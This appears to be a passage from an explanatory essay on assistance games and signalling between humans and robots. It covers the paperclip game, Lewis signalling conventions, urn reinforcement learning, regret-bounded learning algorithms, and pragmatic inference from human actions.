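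Certainty is also hard to undo. If the observer later saw the same woman make two staples for herself, with no robot around, he should conclude that θ is below 0.5. But he has already given every value except 0.5 a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability above zero once it is there.

An observer who allows for mistakes errs in the opposite direction. Suppose he applies the Boltzmann formula, with β = 1, to the value of her own two items. Those values differ so little that he thinks almost anyone might make one of each by accident. He gives a probability of 10.9% to θ lying between the two thresholds before seeing her batch, and 12.0% after seeing it. In the equilibrium, the correct figure after seeing it is 100%. He treats her deliberate message as close to noise, but he too would make 50 of each, because his belief is still symmetrical around 0.5.

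The other two batches also mean something slightly different in the equilibrium. An expert with θ = 0.49 makes two staples, but a human who signals with the same θ does not, so two staples are evidence of a stronger preference for staples. An observer who sees two staples and assumes an expert puts the mean of θ at 0.25 instead of 0.22, and so underestimates the value of 90 staples by about 2.4.

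### How much the signal adds

We can compare the policies by averaging the total payoff over all values of θ. If the robot ignores the human, the mean of its belief stays at 0.5 and it makes 50 of each item. The human makes two of her preferred item, which are worth 1.5 on average.

| | Human's output | Robot's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot ignores the human | 1.50 | 50.00 | 51.50 |
| Robot responds to an expert | 1.50 | 67.50 | 69.00 |
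| Equilibrium with signalling | 1.49 | 67.78 | 69.27 |

The figure of 69.27 comes from adding the three ranges of θ:

2 × 92 × ∫₀^{41/92} (1 − θ) dθ + 51 × 10/92 ≈ 63.73 + 5.54 ≈ 69.27.

It is more revealing to calculate only the gain over an expert demonstration. This gain is zero at both thresholds and rises in a straight line from each to a peak of 5 at θ = 0.5, where the total is 51 instead of 46. The graph of the gain is a triangle with a base of 10/92, so its area is 25/92, or about 0.27.

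Deliberate signalling therefore adds very little in this game, about 0.4% of the total. Reading an expert's ordinary behaviour adds 17.5, and signalling adds another 0.27. The gain at θ = 0.49 is 9%, but only 11% of types gain anything, and those near the thresholds gain almost nothing. A cleverer code could not do much better, since even a robot that knew θ from the start would add less than 0.01 to the equilibrium total.

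Signalling can also lower the average total if too many types do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the posterior mean with a policy whose thresholds are 1/3 and 2/3. The robot's best response to this policy is the same as before, but a third of all types now make one of each, including many who would much prefer 92 of a single item. The average total is 68.1, which is lower than if the human had behaved like an expert and never signalled. With thresholds symmetric around 0.5, signalling beats expert behaviour only if the range for the mixed batch is less than about 0.22 wide. The best range is half that width.

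### Making the mixed batch more useful

The signal adds so little because the message "I am nearly indifferent" is seldom worth sending. To a human with θ = 0.3, 90 staples are worth 63 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so the simpler message serves her well. The third message becomes more useful if the robot makes 65 of each when it mixes, instead of 50, and everything else stays the same.

If the robot ignores the human, it now makes 65 of each, and the average total is 66.5. If it responds to an expert, its belief after two staples still has a mean of 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 on average, slightly more than the 65 from making 65 of each, so it makes only staples. Likewise, it makes only paperclips after two paperclips. The average total is 69.0, the same as before. The better mixed batch doesn't help this pair because an expert practically never makes one of each, so the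 robot practically never makes 65 of each.

A human who takes the robot's response into account chooses between totals of 92 staples, 66 of each, and 92 paperclips. Setting 92(1 − θ) equal to 66 gives a lower threshold of 26/92, or about 0.28, and the upper threshold is 66/92, or about 0.72. She now makes one of each between these thresholds, which is 43% of the possible types. After she makes two staples, the robot's belief about θ has a mean of 13/92, or about 0.14, so 90 staples are worth about 77 and the robot still makes them. After she makes one of each, the mean is 0.5, and 65 of each are better than 90 of either. These policies also form an equilibrium.

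The gain over an expert demonstration is again the area of a triangle, now with a height of 20 and a base of 40/92. This area is about 4.35, so the average total rises to 73.35. In the original game, signalling added a small fraction of what the robot gained by watching an expert. Here it adds more than the 2.5 gained from the expert demonstration.

If the robot can make k of each, the same calculation gives a gain of (k − 45)²/92. Doubling k − 45, the advantage of mixing over specialising at θ = 0.5, makes the signal four times as valuable, because it raises both the number of humans who have reason to signal and the extra value per human who does.

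This formula holds only up to k = 67.5. Above that, a robot that expects an expert does best to mix no matter what the human does, so the human cannot influence it and has no reason to depart from expert behaviour. At k = 70, the two would stay at an average total of 71.5, although a code with all three messages would give them 75.8. In the original game, starting from an expert and letting each player respond in turn quickly led to the code, but this method can also stop before reaching a good code.

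*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) returns to the navigation example from the 2016 paper, in which teaching helped the robot a great deal. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid, and the robot then tried to collect as much reward as possible on its own. The reward at each square depended on its distance from several fixed points, and the robot used a standard IRL algorithm to estimate how much the human valued being near each point. The experiment measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the human's preference, for 500 randomly drawn preferences in each version. With three points, the average regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after demonstrations chosen to teach. With ten points, the averages were 16.1 and 4.3.

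The expert demonstrations in that grid left most of the map unexplained, whereas an expert who makes two staples has told the robot nearly everything it can use. How much teaching helps therefore depends on how much information ordinary behaviour leaves out and whether the robot can act on that information. The simulated teacher had a considerable advantage in the experiment, though, because it knew which algorithm the robot would use, and the researchers had tuned in advance how the teacher balanced earning reward against teaching.

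### What the theorem proves about people

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the paperclip game to prove a general theorem. Suppose that the robot's policy is a best response to expert demonstrations. Then there are apprenticeship games in which the human's best response to that robot is something other than an expert demonstration. If π^E is the expert policy and br(·) is the other player's best response, the theorem says that in some games

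br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E.

One example is enough to prove the theorem, and the human with θ = 0.49 is such an example. The theorem shows that a robot acting on the demonstration-by-expert assumption can give the human a reason to violate it.

The proof does depend on how the expert breaks the tie when θ is exactly 0.5. She makes one of each, which is why the robot makes 50 of each after seeing a mixed batch. If she broke the tie another way, an expert would never make a mixed batch, and the robot could believe anything on seeing one. It might infer that she wanted staples. She would then never have reason to make a mixed batch, and expert demonstration would be a best response after all.

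This weakness disappears once the expert makes occasional mistakes. With the Boltzmann formula, every type sometimes makes one of each, and types equally far from 0.5 on either side do so equally often. The mean of the robot's belief after a mixed batch is therefore exactly 0.5, with no special rule for ties. At β = 1 the mean after two staples is about 0.35, so the robot still responds with 90 staples. The human chooses among the same three totals as before, with the same two thresholds.

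Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn fast, even when other demonstrations would earn more reward. They add that wrong assumptions about users are a notorious source of software bugs. The paperclip game lends some support to their conclusion, because the human needs to know little in order to signal. She doesn't have to understand Bayes' rule or the robot's beliefs. If she has seen how the robot responds to each of the three batches, she can compare 92 staples with 51 paperclips and 51 staples and pick whichever she prefers.

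But the theorem is about incentives, and in this game they are weak. About 89% of types do best by behaving exactly like an expert, so most users would never have an occasion to discover the signal. A user who never signalled would lose only 0.27 on average, and one who signalled too often could lose more. Watching people play the original game would therefore be a poor test of whether they signal to robots, since most would make the same batch either way. The version where the robot can make 65 of each would be a better test, because the predicted behaviour differs from an expert's for 43% of types.

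The theorem also assumes that the human works out her best response correctly. Hadfield-Menell concedes in his thesis that there is plenty of evidence that game theory does not predict human behaviour perfectly. A user with θ = 0.49 might make two staples just because she likes staples slightly better, and then be puzzled to receive 90 more. A robot that expected her to follow the equilibrium would wrongly conclude from her two staples that θ was below 0.446.

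## When a shared code arises, and which one

The human and the robot in the paperclip game reach a good code almost at once because the robot starts by assuming the human is an expert. Other starting points can lead to other codes, or to none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that computing the best pair of policies does not solve the game, since a real robot also faces coordination problems and uncertainty about the human's strategy. The computation assumes somebody can program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible". They leave open how two independent players would reach policies that are best responses to each other.

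### Six codes for three messages

Imagine that the human makes two paperclips when she wants staples and two staples when she wants paperclips. The robot knows this and makes 90 of the item she wants. When she wants staples, the total is worth

2θ + 90(1 − θ) = 90 − 88θ

to her. Making one of each still leads to a total of 51, so she is indifferent between the two at θ = 39/88, or about 0.443. By symmetry, the upper threshold is 49/88, or about 0.557. When the robot sees two paperclips, it concludes that θ is below 39/88, with a mean of 0.22, so 90 staples are clearly its best response. The human has no reason to change either. If she wanted staples and made two staples, she would get 90 paperclips.

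The average total under this reversed code is

2 × ∫₀^{39/88} (90 − 88θ) dθ + 51 × 10/88 ≈ 62.489 + 5.795 ≈ 68.28.

The robot correctly infers what she wants every time, but the pair still scores less than the 69.00 it would get if she behaved like an expert and never thought about the robot's beliefs.

There are six ways to match her three batches with the three messages "staples", "nearly indifferent" and "paperclips". Each of them is an equilibrium, with slightly different thresholds:

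| If she wants staples | If she is nearly indifferent | If she wants paperclips | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | One of each | Two paperclips | 69.27 |
| Two staples | Two paperclips | One of each | 69.03 |
| One of each | Two staples | Two paperclips | 69.03 |
| Two paperclips | Two staples | One of each | 68.53 |
| One of each | Two paperclips | Two staples | 68.53 |
| Two paperclips | One of each | Two staples | 68.28 |

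The totals are close together because with a bad code she loses at most the value of her own two items, while the robot's much larger batch is right in every row. The players lose far more if they use different codes. The average total is 23.9 if she follows the reversed code and the robot expects the one in the first row, and 24.8 if it is the other way round. Both are less than half of the 51.50 they would get if the robot ignored her.

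The robot's best response to two staples or two paperclips is therefore to make 50 of each, unless it is at least 60% sure which of these two codes she is using.

### Why silence is hard to sustain

The paperclip game also has a pooling equilibrium, in which the human tells the robot nothing about her preference. She makes one of each item whatever she prefers, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total value is always 51. Pooling is easy to sustain in Lewis's game, but it is harder here because the items she makes have value themselves, so she is tempted to make the kind she prefers.

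Whether she gives in to the temptation depends on how the robot would respond to, say, two paperclips:

- If it made 50 of each, she would get 50 + 2θ, which is more than 51 whenever θ is above 0.5.
- If it made 90 paperclips, she would gain whenever θ was above 0.554.
- If it made 90 staples, she would gain whenever θ was below 0.443.

No single response deters every type, so pooling fails against any robot that always responds in the same way. It can survive only if the robot randomises. Suppose that after two paperclips it makes 50 of each with probability p and 90 staples otherwise. Her expected total is then

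2θ + 50p + 90(1 − p)(1 − θ).

This is linear in θ, so it stays at or below 51 for every type if it does so at θ = 0 and θ = 1. The first condition requires p to be at least 0.975, and the second requires it to be at most 0.98. The robot must also respond to two staples in the mirror-image way, making 50 of each with a probability in the same range and 90 paperclips otherwise.

The robot will randomise only if both options look equally good to it, which happens when the mean of its belief about θ is 4/9. It therefore has to treat two paperclips as weak evidence that she wants staples. The definition of equilibrium allows this because no type makes two paperclips in this equilibrium.

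But the belief is implausible, because it treats two paperclips as evidence against a preference for paperclips. Two paperclips are worth more to her than one of each only if she prefers paperclips. Somebody who made two out of habit, or before she had worked out how the robot would respond, would probably like paperclips. A robot that allowed for such people would raise its estimate of θ after seeing two paperclips, and the equilibrium would no longer hold. Even with this belief, the robot is indifferent between the two batches, so it has no reason to choose a probability inside a range half a percentage point wide.

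### What an informative code requires

Shared interests help a shared code arise, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient. Spence's workers reveal their productivity to an employer who would rather pay them less, and Sobel's babbling equilibria, in which signals carry no information, exist even when players want exactly the same thing. A shared payoff does guarantee that the best code is an equilibrium, because if one player could gain by deviating from it, both would gain, and it would not be the best code.

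A shared code needs enough distinct actions. In Lewis's game with n equally likely types and k signals, where k is less than n, the players' probability of success is at most k/n. But a robot needs only as many messages as it has responses worth choosing between, so three batches are enough for infinitely many values of θ. A series of actions can also make up for a small repertoire, since ten choices between two actions give 1,024 possible messages. Even with enough signals, the players may not agree on what the signals mean.

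A code can work without a common prior. In the best code for the paperclip game, two staples mean that θ is below 41/92, or 0.4457. The robot should then make 90 staples if the mean of its belief is below 4/9, or 0.4444, which it will be unless nearly all of that belief lies between those two numbers. One of each means that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, where making 50 of each is always best. A common prior helps when a signal only shifts the odds, as early milk did for the robot that read it according to the woman's old habits and gave her tea. But a common prior is never enough, because two players can agree on how common each type is and still disagree about the code.

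A natural starting interpretation mainly determines which code the players reach. Combined with best responses, it can also be enough to produce a code, as it was when the robot started by assuming an expert and could make 50 of each. It was not enough when the robot could make 70 of each, because the robot then had no reason to respond to the human at all. Players can also learn a code without a natural starting interpretation if they play repeatedly and find out how they did.

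The players also don't need such feedback when the actions have a natural reading. But in Lewis's game, swapping the two signals changes no payoff, so without feedback or a prior agreement the players can only guess. Whether feedback is enough depends on how many types there are, how common each one is, and how the players learn.

### Learning from success and failure

A simple model of learning uses urns. The sender has an urn for each type, and each of these urns starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, and each of these starts with one ball for each act. In each round, a type is chosen at random. The sender draws a ball from that type's urn and sends the signal written on it, then the receiver draws a ball from that signal's urn and performs the act written on it. Both put their balls back, and if the act was right, each adds another ball of the same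 kind to the urn they drew from. Neither needs to reason about the other or know that the other exists.

In the game with two equally likely types, this pair begins by succeeding half the time. Suppose their first success comes when the type is θ1, the signal is A and the act is 1. The sender will now send A for θ1 two times in three, and the receiver will respond to A with act 1 two times in three. Their chance of success rises only from 50% to 51.4%. But signal A now tends to produce the wrong act for θ2, so when the pair succeed with θ2, the signal will be B 60% of the time. Early chance successes make the pair more likely to use one of the two codes, and later successes reinforce that code.

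Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that with two equally likely types the urns lead to a perfect code with probability 1, even though the game has other equilibria. This convergence can take a long time. Barrett (2006) ran the two-type game 1,000 times in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*. Three pairs succeeded in fewer than 80% of their first million rounds, though all three later approached a perfect code.

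Learners often fail to reach a perfect code in larger games. In Barrett's simulations, they failed in 9.6% of runs with three types and three signals, 21.9% with four of each and 59.4% with eight of each. In all the three-type failures, the sender used two signals for one type and the same signal for both of the others, and the pair succeeded two times in three. Huttegger and Skyrms also describe this kind of partial pooling. The pair cannot easily escape it. The sender could use the extra signal to tell the two pooled types apart, but the receiver always takes that signal to mean the first type, so every such attempt would fail.

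Most of the failures with eight types were mild. In Barrett's breakdown, 54.8% of all runs had success rates between 75% and 87.5%. A code that confuses only two of the eight types succeeds 87.5% of the time, while always performing the same act would succeed 12.5% of the time. So these learners nearly always acquired a useful code, though usually an imperfect one.

*Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) proves that, when types are equally likely, the urns can settle on partial pooling for good, so more rounds would not necessarily help the stuck pairs. In these outcomes, one type may have several signals to itself, or several types may share one signal, but no connected group of types and signals has both features. Every such outcome has some chance of occurring, which contradicts Barrett's conjecture that the learners always end up succeeding at least half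 the time when there are as many signals as types. With eight types, seven could share a single signal while the eighth used all the others, and the pair would then succeed only one time in four. None of Barrett's 1,000 runs with eight types fell below one in two, so such outcomes must be very rare.

A perfect code is less likely to arise when some types are more common than others. Barrett ran a three-type game 100 times for each of several distributions. When the types were equally likely, 92 runs reached a perfect code. When one type came up half the time and the others a quarter each, 42 did. When one type came up 80% of the time and the others 10% each, none did, and in 37 of those runs the pair succeeded 80% of the time, which they could have managed by always performing the act for the common type. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives a similar explanation for evolving populations: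 the act suited to the most probable state succeeds often enough by itself that signalling may never become established. If a household robot learned this way from a woman who wants coffee on eight mornings in ten, it might settle into making coffee and never learn how she asks for anything else.

Several changes make failure less likely. Adding a fourth signal to the three-type game reduced Barrett's failure rate from 12% to 1.5% over 200 runs. With four types, removing a ball after each failure, as well as adding one after each success, raised the success rate from 78.1% to 99.2% because it let the pair unlearn bad habits. With eight types, the same penalty was too harsh and lowered the success rate from 40.6% to 18.5%, but a penalty half the size of the reward raised it to 88.8%. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* simulated populations in which children learned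 signals from their parents, and fewer populations got stuck in partial pooling when the children made more errors.

In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, Shearer studies a learning rule that breaks each choice into a sequence of yes-or-no decisions. He proves that it reaches an optimal code in every game with as many signals as types, however unequal the types' probabilities. So when urn learners get stuck in a worse code, the urn rule is as much a cause as the game.

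People are better than urn models at developing a shared code, but they have trouble with the same games. In the experiments of *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015), small groups quickly developed conventions for what signals meant, but they were less likely to do so when there were more than two states or when some states were more common than others.

### A human who leads and an assistant who follows

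Lewis's game differs from an assistance game in two ways that matter for learning. Chance picks a new type in every round of Lewis's game, so the players can practise the whole code, whereas the human's preference in the original assistance game never changes. The signals in Lewis's game also have no direct effect on the payoff. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version that combines the changing type with human actions that affect the payoff directly.

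Their game has T rounds. In each round, the human has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The assistant sees only this reward. The human knows her preference, so she can also work out the reward for every other combination of actions.

To judge how well the two are learning, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare them with the best fixed pair of policies that anyone could have picked with hindsight. If r_t is the reward in round t, the regret is

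α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T),

where α is the share of the best total that the players are aiming for. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks to nothing, and in the long run the players get at least the share α of the best pair's average. The algorithms achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The first obstacle is the number of possible policies. If θ in the paperclip game took only the 101 values 0, 0.01 and so on up to 1, the human would have 3¹⁰¹ policies, or about 10⁴⁸. But once the assistant's policy is fixed, her best response is easy to find, because for each preference she picks the action that leads to the best result. The search therefore only has to cover the assistant's policies. There are 27 of these in the paperclip game, but about 10²⁶ in a game with 20 actions on each side, which is far too many to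 try.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues address this problem using submodularity, or diminishing returns. They treat the assistant's policy as a list that pairs each human action with a response. A new pair helps only with preferences that the existing pairs serve badly, so each addition is worth less as the list grows. Efficient methods for maximising submodular quantities already existed, and they guarantee at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value.

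The second obstacle is coordination, since nobody controls both players. The solution is to let the human lead. She runs an algorithm that uses her past preferences to plan policies for both players, then follows her own half of the plan. The assistant doesn't know the plan, so it learns its half by trial and error, keeping a separate record for each human action of which responses have worked well.

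This works only if she seldom changes the plan, because each change can make what the assistant has learned obsolete. The assistant also has to notice when what it has learned no longer applies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair's regret is at most the regret of the plan itself, plus the assistant's tracking regret (what it loses while catching up with her changes), plus a small allowance for the chance that she changes the plan unusually often.

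The growth rate follows from this. The human's algorithm changes the plan roughly √T times, ignoring logarithms and the numbers of actions. The regret of a good tracking method grows like √(pT) if the target changes p times. With p = √T, that gives

√(√T × T) = T^{3/4}.

### Agreeing on a codebook first

The rate improves to √T if the two players can agree before the game on a codebook that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies. Whenever the human changes the plan, she spells out the assistant's new policy with her next few actions, so the assistant no longer has to find it by trial and error.

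The assistant also has to know when the human's actions spell out a message and when she is just acting. So before the game, the two players choose a random string of actions that she will perform before each message. If the string is long enough, she will almost certainly never perform it by accident. With three possible actions and a million rounds, the string is 26 actions long, and spelling out the policy takes another three.

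To cut the average regret per round to a tenth, the players need about 10,000 times as many rounds if total regret grows as T^{3/4}, but about 100 times as many if it grows as √T. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Nobody knows whether players can reach that rate without a codebook, which is itself a convention of the kind Lewis set out to explain.

### Why 63%

Players who share every goal may still settle for 63% of the best payoff, because finding the best code can be hard even for someone who controls both players and knows how common each preference is.

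Suppose a robot cook can prepare several hundred different lunches, each of which suits some of a woman's possible moods, and she has three gestures for telling it what to make. The robot can respond with at most three different lunches, so the best code uses the three that together suit the most moods. Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem. A simple approach is to pick one lunch at a time, always the one that suits the most moods not yet covered. Each pick closes at least a third of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage, so three picks achieve at least 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, of it. With k gestures the guarantee is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, which approaches 1 − 1/e as k grows.

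Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any share larger than 1 − 1/e is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this limit to learning. If an efficient pair of learners could reliably do better than 1 − 1/e in every assistance game, one could give them random moods, look through the policies they tried, and use these to solve the coverage problems that Feige showed to be hard. That would imply RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe. It means roughly that fast randomised methods could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

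The limit applies to methods that must work efficiently in every game, however large. A computer can still compare all 27 robot policies in the paperclip game and find the best one.

The usefulness of the 63% guarantee also depends on the game. In the paperclip game, 63% of 69.27 is 43.8, and the pair would get 51 by pooling, so the guarantee would hold even if the robot learned nothing about the human's preference. In Lewis's game with eight equally likely types, pooling succeeds only 12.5% of the time, so the pair cannot reach 63% without a fairly good code. Barrett's eight-type runs used only urns, and at least 95% of them exceeded 63%, but urns have no such guarantee. The 2026 algorithms may well exceed their guarantee in practice, but the paper reports no experiments.

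### What the algorithms ask of the human

The assistant has to see the reward after every round, unlike the robot in the original assistance game. In a kitchen, somebody would have to score every breakfast honestly and on a consistent scale. The urn learners also need feedback, but only on whether they succeeded.

The sequence of preferences must also not depend on what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep regret low if an adversary picks each preference after studying the play so far. With three preferences and two signals, the players could then lose at least one round in six compared with the best fixed pair, however long they practised. Real preferences react to what a robot does. A woman who has had tea three days running, for example, may then want coffee. The guarantee no longer covers her, though the robot might still learn well because she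 isn't an adversary.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the human runs the prescribed algorithm. She would have to remember all her past preferences, plan for both players, and stick to her half of the plan while the assistant was still getting its half wrong. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell says the human policy is "not arbitrary or controllable", because biology, training and upbringing limit it.

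The codebook version needs even more rounds. With three actions on each side and a million rounds, the proof allows for about 41,000 changes of plan. At 29 rounds per announcement, these could take up 1.2 million rounds, more than the game has, so the proof guarantees nothing for a game of that length. Worst-case limits like this are usually pessimistic, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say their results may depend too heavily on the numbers of actions.

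A designer controls only the assistant, whose half of the method is much less demanding than the human's. The assistant needs a list of its possible actions and access to the rewards, and it can use any standard method with low tracking regret. If the human has steady habits, the assistant learns the best response to them, even if she hasn't planned a code. Suppose she played the paperclip game repeatedly, with a new preference each time, and always made the items she liked better. The assistant would learn to make 90 of the same item, and their average total would approach 69.00, which is 99.6% of the average under the best code. If she had started with the reversed code, the assistant would learn that instead, and their average total would approach 68.28.

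## Reading an action as a deliberate signal

Players who learn a code by trial and error need feedback and many rounds. A robot that has just met someone has neither, but it can work out what her action would mean if she had chosen it for the robot to see. To do this, it has to model a person who is herself modelling a simpler robot. Researchers have used the same kind of reasoning to explain how listeners understand words and how a robot's movements can show what it is about to do.

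### Words and arm movements

Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table, and someone asks for "the blue one". Two objects are blue, but she probably means the square, because if she had wanted the circle she could have said "circle", which fits only one object.

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, quantified this with what is now called the rational speech act model. A literal listener treats every object that fits the word as equally likely. A speaker who wants to inform that listener chooses among the words that are true of her object, with probabilities proportional to 1/|w|, where |w| is the number of objects the word fits. A pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer the object from the speaker's word. Suppose "blue" and "square" each fit two objects and "circle" fits one. A speaker who means the blue square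 says "blue" half the time, and one who means the blue circle says it a third of the time. If all the objects are equally likely beforehand, a pragmatic listener who hears "blue" gives the square a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

The 1/|w| rule is a special case of the Boltzmann formula. Frank and Goodman (2012) derive the rule in *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* from a speaker who values being understood by the literal listener, with the rationality parameter α set to 1. As α grows, the listener's probability rises from 0.6 towards 1.

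An online test of the model had 745 participants, each of whom saw a single set of objects. One group bet on which word a speaker would use, and the model's predictions correlated with their bets at 0.98. A second group bet on which object a speaker was most likely to mean by an unknown word. A third group made the same kind of bet after hearing a real word. With the second group's bets as the prior, the model's predictions correlated with the third group's bets at 0.99.

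The figure of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, point out that in about a third of the trials the word fitted only one object, and in another 40% reasoning could not determine which object was meant. Only about 17% were like the blue square. In their own three experiments, the model predicted listeners' choices no better than a literal listener did. Speakers chose informative words, but listeners rarely took this into account. For a robot that interprets human actions, this is less worrying than the reverse would be, because the human is the sender and a designer can program the receiver.

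The robot can also be the sender. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, planned arm movements that let an onlooker tell early on which object the robot is reaching for. Their onlooker expects efficient movements. In the version that Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out, she sees part of a movement and gives each possible goal G a probability proportional to

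P(G) exp(−d_G),

where d_G is the detour, the extra cost of reaching G by way of the movement so far instead of by the best route.

Suppose two bottles stand close together, an onlooker initially thinks the robot is equally likely to reach for either, and its target is the one on the right. If it reaches straight for that bottle, the detour is 0 for the right bottle and perhaps 0.3 for the left, so the onlooker gives the right bottle a probability of 57%. If the arm swings out to the right first, the detours might be 0.2 and 1.2, and the probability rises to 73%. Dragan and Srinivasa had the planner maximise this probability over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part. The planner produced exaggerated movements without being told to exaggerate.

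In tests with novices, such movements helped people identify the goal sooner, though the effect was small. Once the detour passed a certain size, people became less sure of the goal, and more of them believed the robot was doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a movement may depart from what people expect. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) extends the idea to a robot that has no goal of its own and uses its movements to show its estimate of the user's goal.

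### Four steps to a pragmatic reading

In an assistance game, the human communicates through actions instead of words. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives a four-step procedure for interpreting them. Let Q(a_H, a_R; θ) be the total reward if the human does a_H, the robot responds with a_R, and the robot knows θ from then on.

1. *Literal human.* For each θ, the robot works out how a person would act if she were working alone, using the Boltzmann formula with rationality β_H.
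2. *Literal robot.* For each action a_H, it works out what a robot that expected a literal human would believe, and how that robot would reply. The reply is also Boltzmann-rational, with its own parameter β_R.
3. *Pedagogic human.* For each θ, it works out what each of her actions would be worth if the literal robot replied, Σ P(a_R | a_H) Q(a_H, a_R; θ), and how likely she would then be to choose each action.
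4. *Pragmatic robot.* It sees what the human actually does, applies Bayes' rule with the probabilities from step 3, and chooses the reply with the highest expected value of Q.

The first three steps are calculations about imaginary players, and only the reply in step 4 affects the world. The definition of Q is optimistic because it assumes a single action will settle the robot's uncertainty.

In an earlier paper, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and colleagues looked for a fixed point instead of using separate levels. At the fixed point, the human chooses her actions with the robot's interpretation in mind, and the robot's interpretation is correct for a human who chooses that way. In their cooking example, a woman wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot fails to work out what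 she wants, while a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach.

With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pedagogic human and pragmatic robot cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the literal pair. At β = 1, the figures were 29% and 24%, because a human who acts so erratically conveys little, even when trying to teach. With a perfectly rational human, they were 100% and 71%. These figures were all calculated using model humans that behaved exactly as the robot expected.

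### The literal robot's ceiling

Lazarski and Fisac illustrate the four steps with a woman and a robot building a shape out of four blocks. The woman knows which of two shapes she wants. She puts down the first block and the robot puts one on top of it. Both shapes include these two blocks, so the robot has learned nothing yet. She then places a third block and the robot places the fourth.

The low shape needs both of the remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct placement earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1, so the joint rewards are:

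| | Low shape: robot adds side | Low shape: robot adds top | Tall shape: robot adds side | Tall shape: robot adds top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Woman adds side** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Woman adds top** | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Let b be the robot's prior for the low shape. If the woman is literal and perfectly rational, she always adds a side block when she wants the low shape. When she wants the tall shape, both placements are right, so she adds a side block half the time. After a side placement, the literal robot's posterior for the low shape is therefore

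b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2 this is 0.4/1.2, or 1/3. Lazarski and Fisac call it an inference ceiling, because the robot can't exceed it by assuming she is more rational. If β_H = 1 and she considers only whether her own block is right, the posterior is 0.31. As β_H grows, the posterior approaches 1/3, because even a perfectly rational woman who wanted the tall shape would place a side block half the time.

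If the robot's posterior for the low shape is p, another side block has an expected reward of 2p and a top block has 2(1 − p). The robot therefore adds a side block only if p is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. With b = 0.2, the robot finishes the tall shape whichever block she adds. If she adds a side block, it adds a top block. If she adds a top block, the robot rules out the low shape and adds a side block. The pair earn 2 when she wants the tall shape and 0 when she wants the low one, an average of 1.6.

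More generally, suppose the action she takes is one of k best actions for the goal she has in mind and one of m for the rival goal. The ceiling is then

mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

If k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing from the action. If the rival goal allowed ten equally good placements and hers only one, the ceiling at b = 0.2 would be 0.71, which is enough for the robot to help her. The ceiling is therefore most limiting when the rival goal allows almost as few good placements as her own.

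### One more level

Now suppose the woman expects the literal robot to reply, but a little noisily, with β_R = 1. After her side block, the robot values another side block at 0.67 and a top block at 1.33, so it adds a side block with probability 0.34. After her top block, it values a side block at 2 and a top block at 0, so it adds a side block with probability 0.88. Her two placements are then worth:

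| | If she wants the low shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Add a side block | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Add a top block | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She now has one best placement for each shape. For the low shape she should add a side block, as before. For the tall shape she should add a top block, because this rules out the low shape and makes the robot less likely to slip. The pragmatic robot models her as reasoning this way. If she is perfectly rational, it can infer from a side block that she wants the low shape, so it adds another side block. The pair earn 2 whichever shape she wants.

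This argument works only if the imagined literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. Otherwise, it would finish the tall shape whatever she did. Both her placements would then be worth 0 if she wanted the low shape and 2 if she wanted the tall one, so she would have no reason to prefer either. A pragmatic robot that expected her to choose at random would learn nothing from a side block and would stay at 0.2, while even the literal robot would reach 1/3.

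The literal human and the error-free literal robot are already in equilibrium when b = 0.2. The robot's replies are the best responses to a literal human, and she can't do better by changing her placements. If each only looked for a better response to the other, they could stay there permanently, like the paperclip pair whose robot could make 70 of each item.

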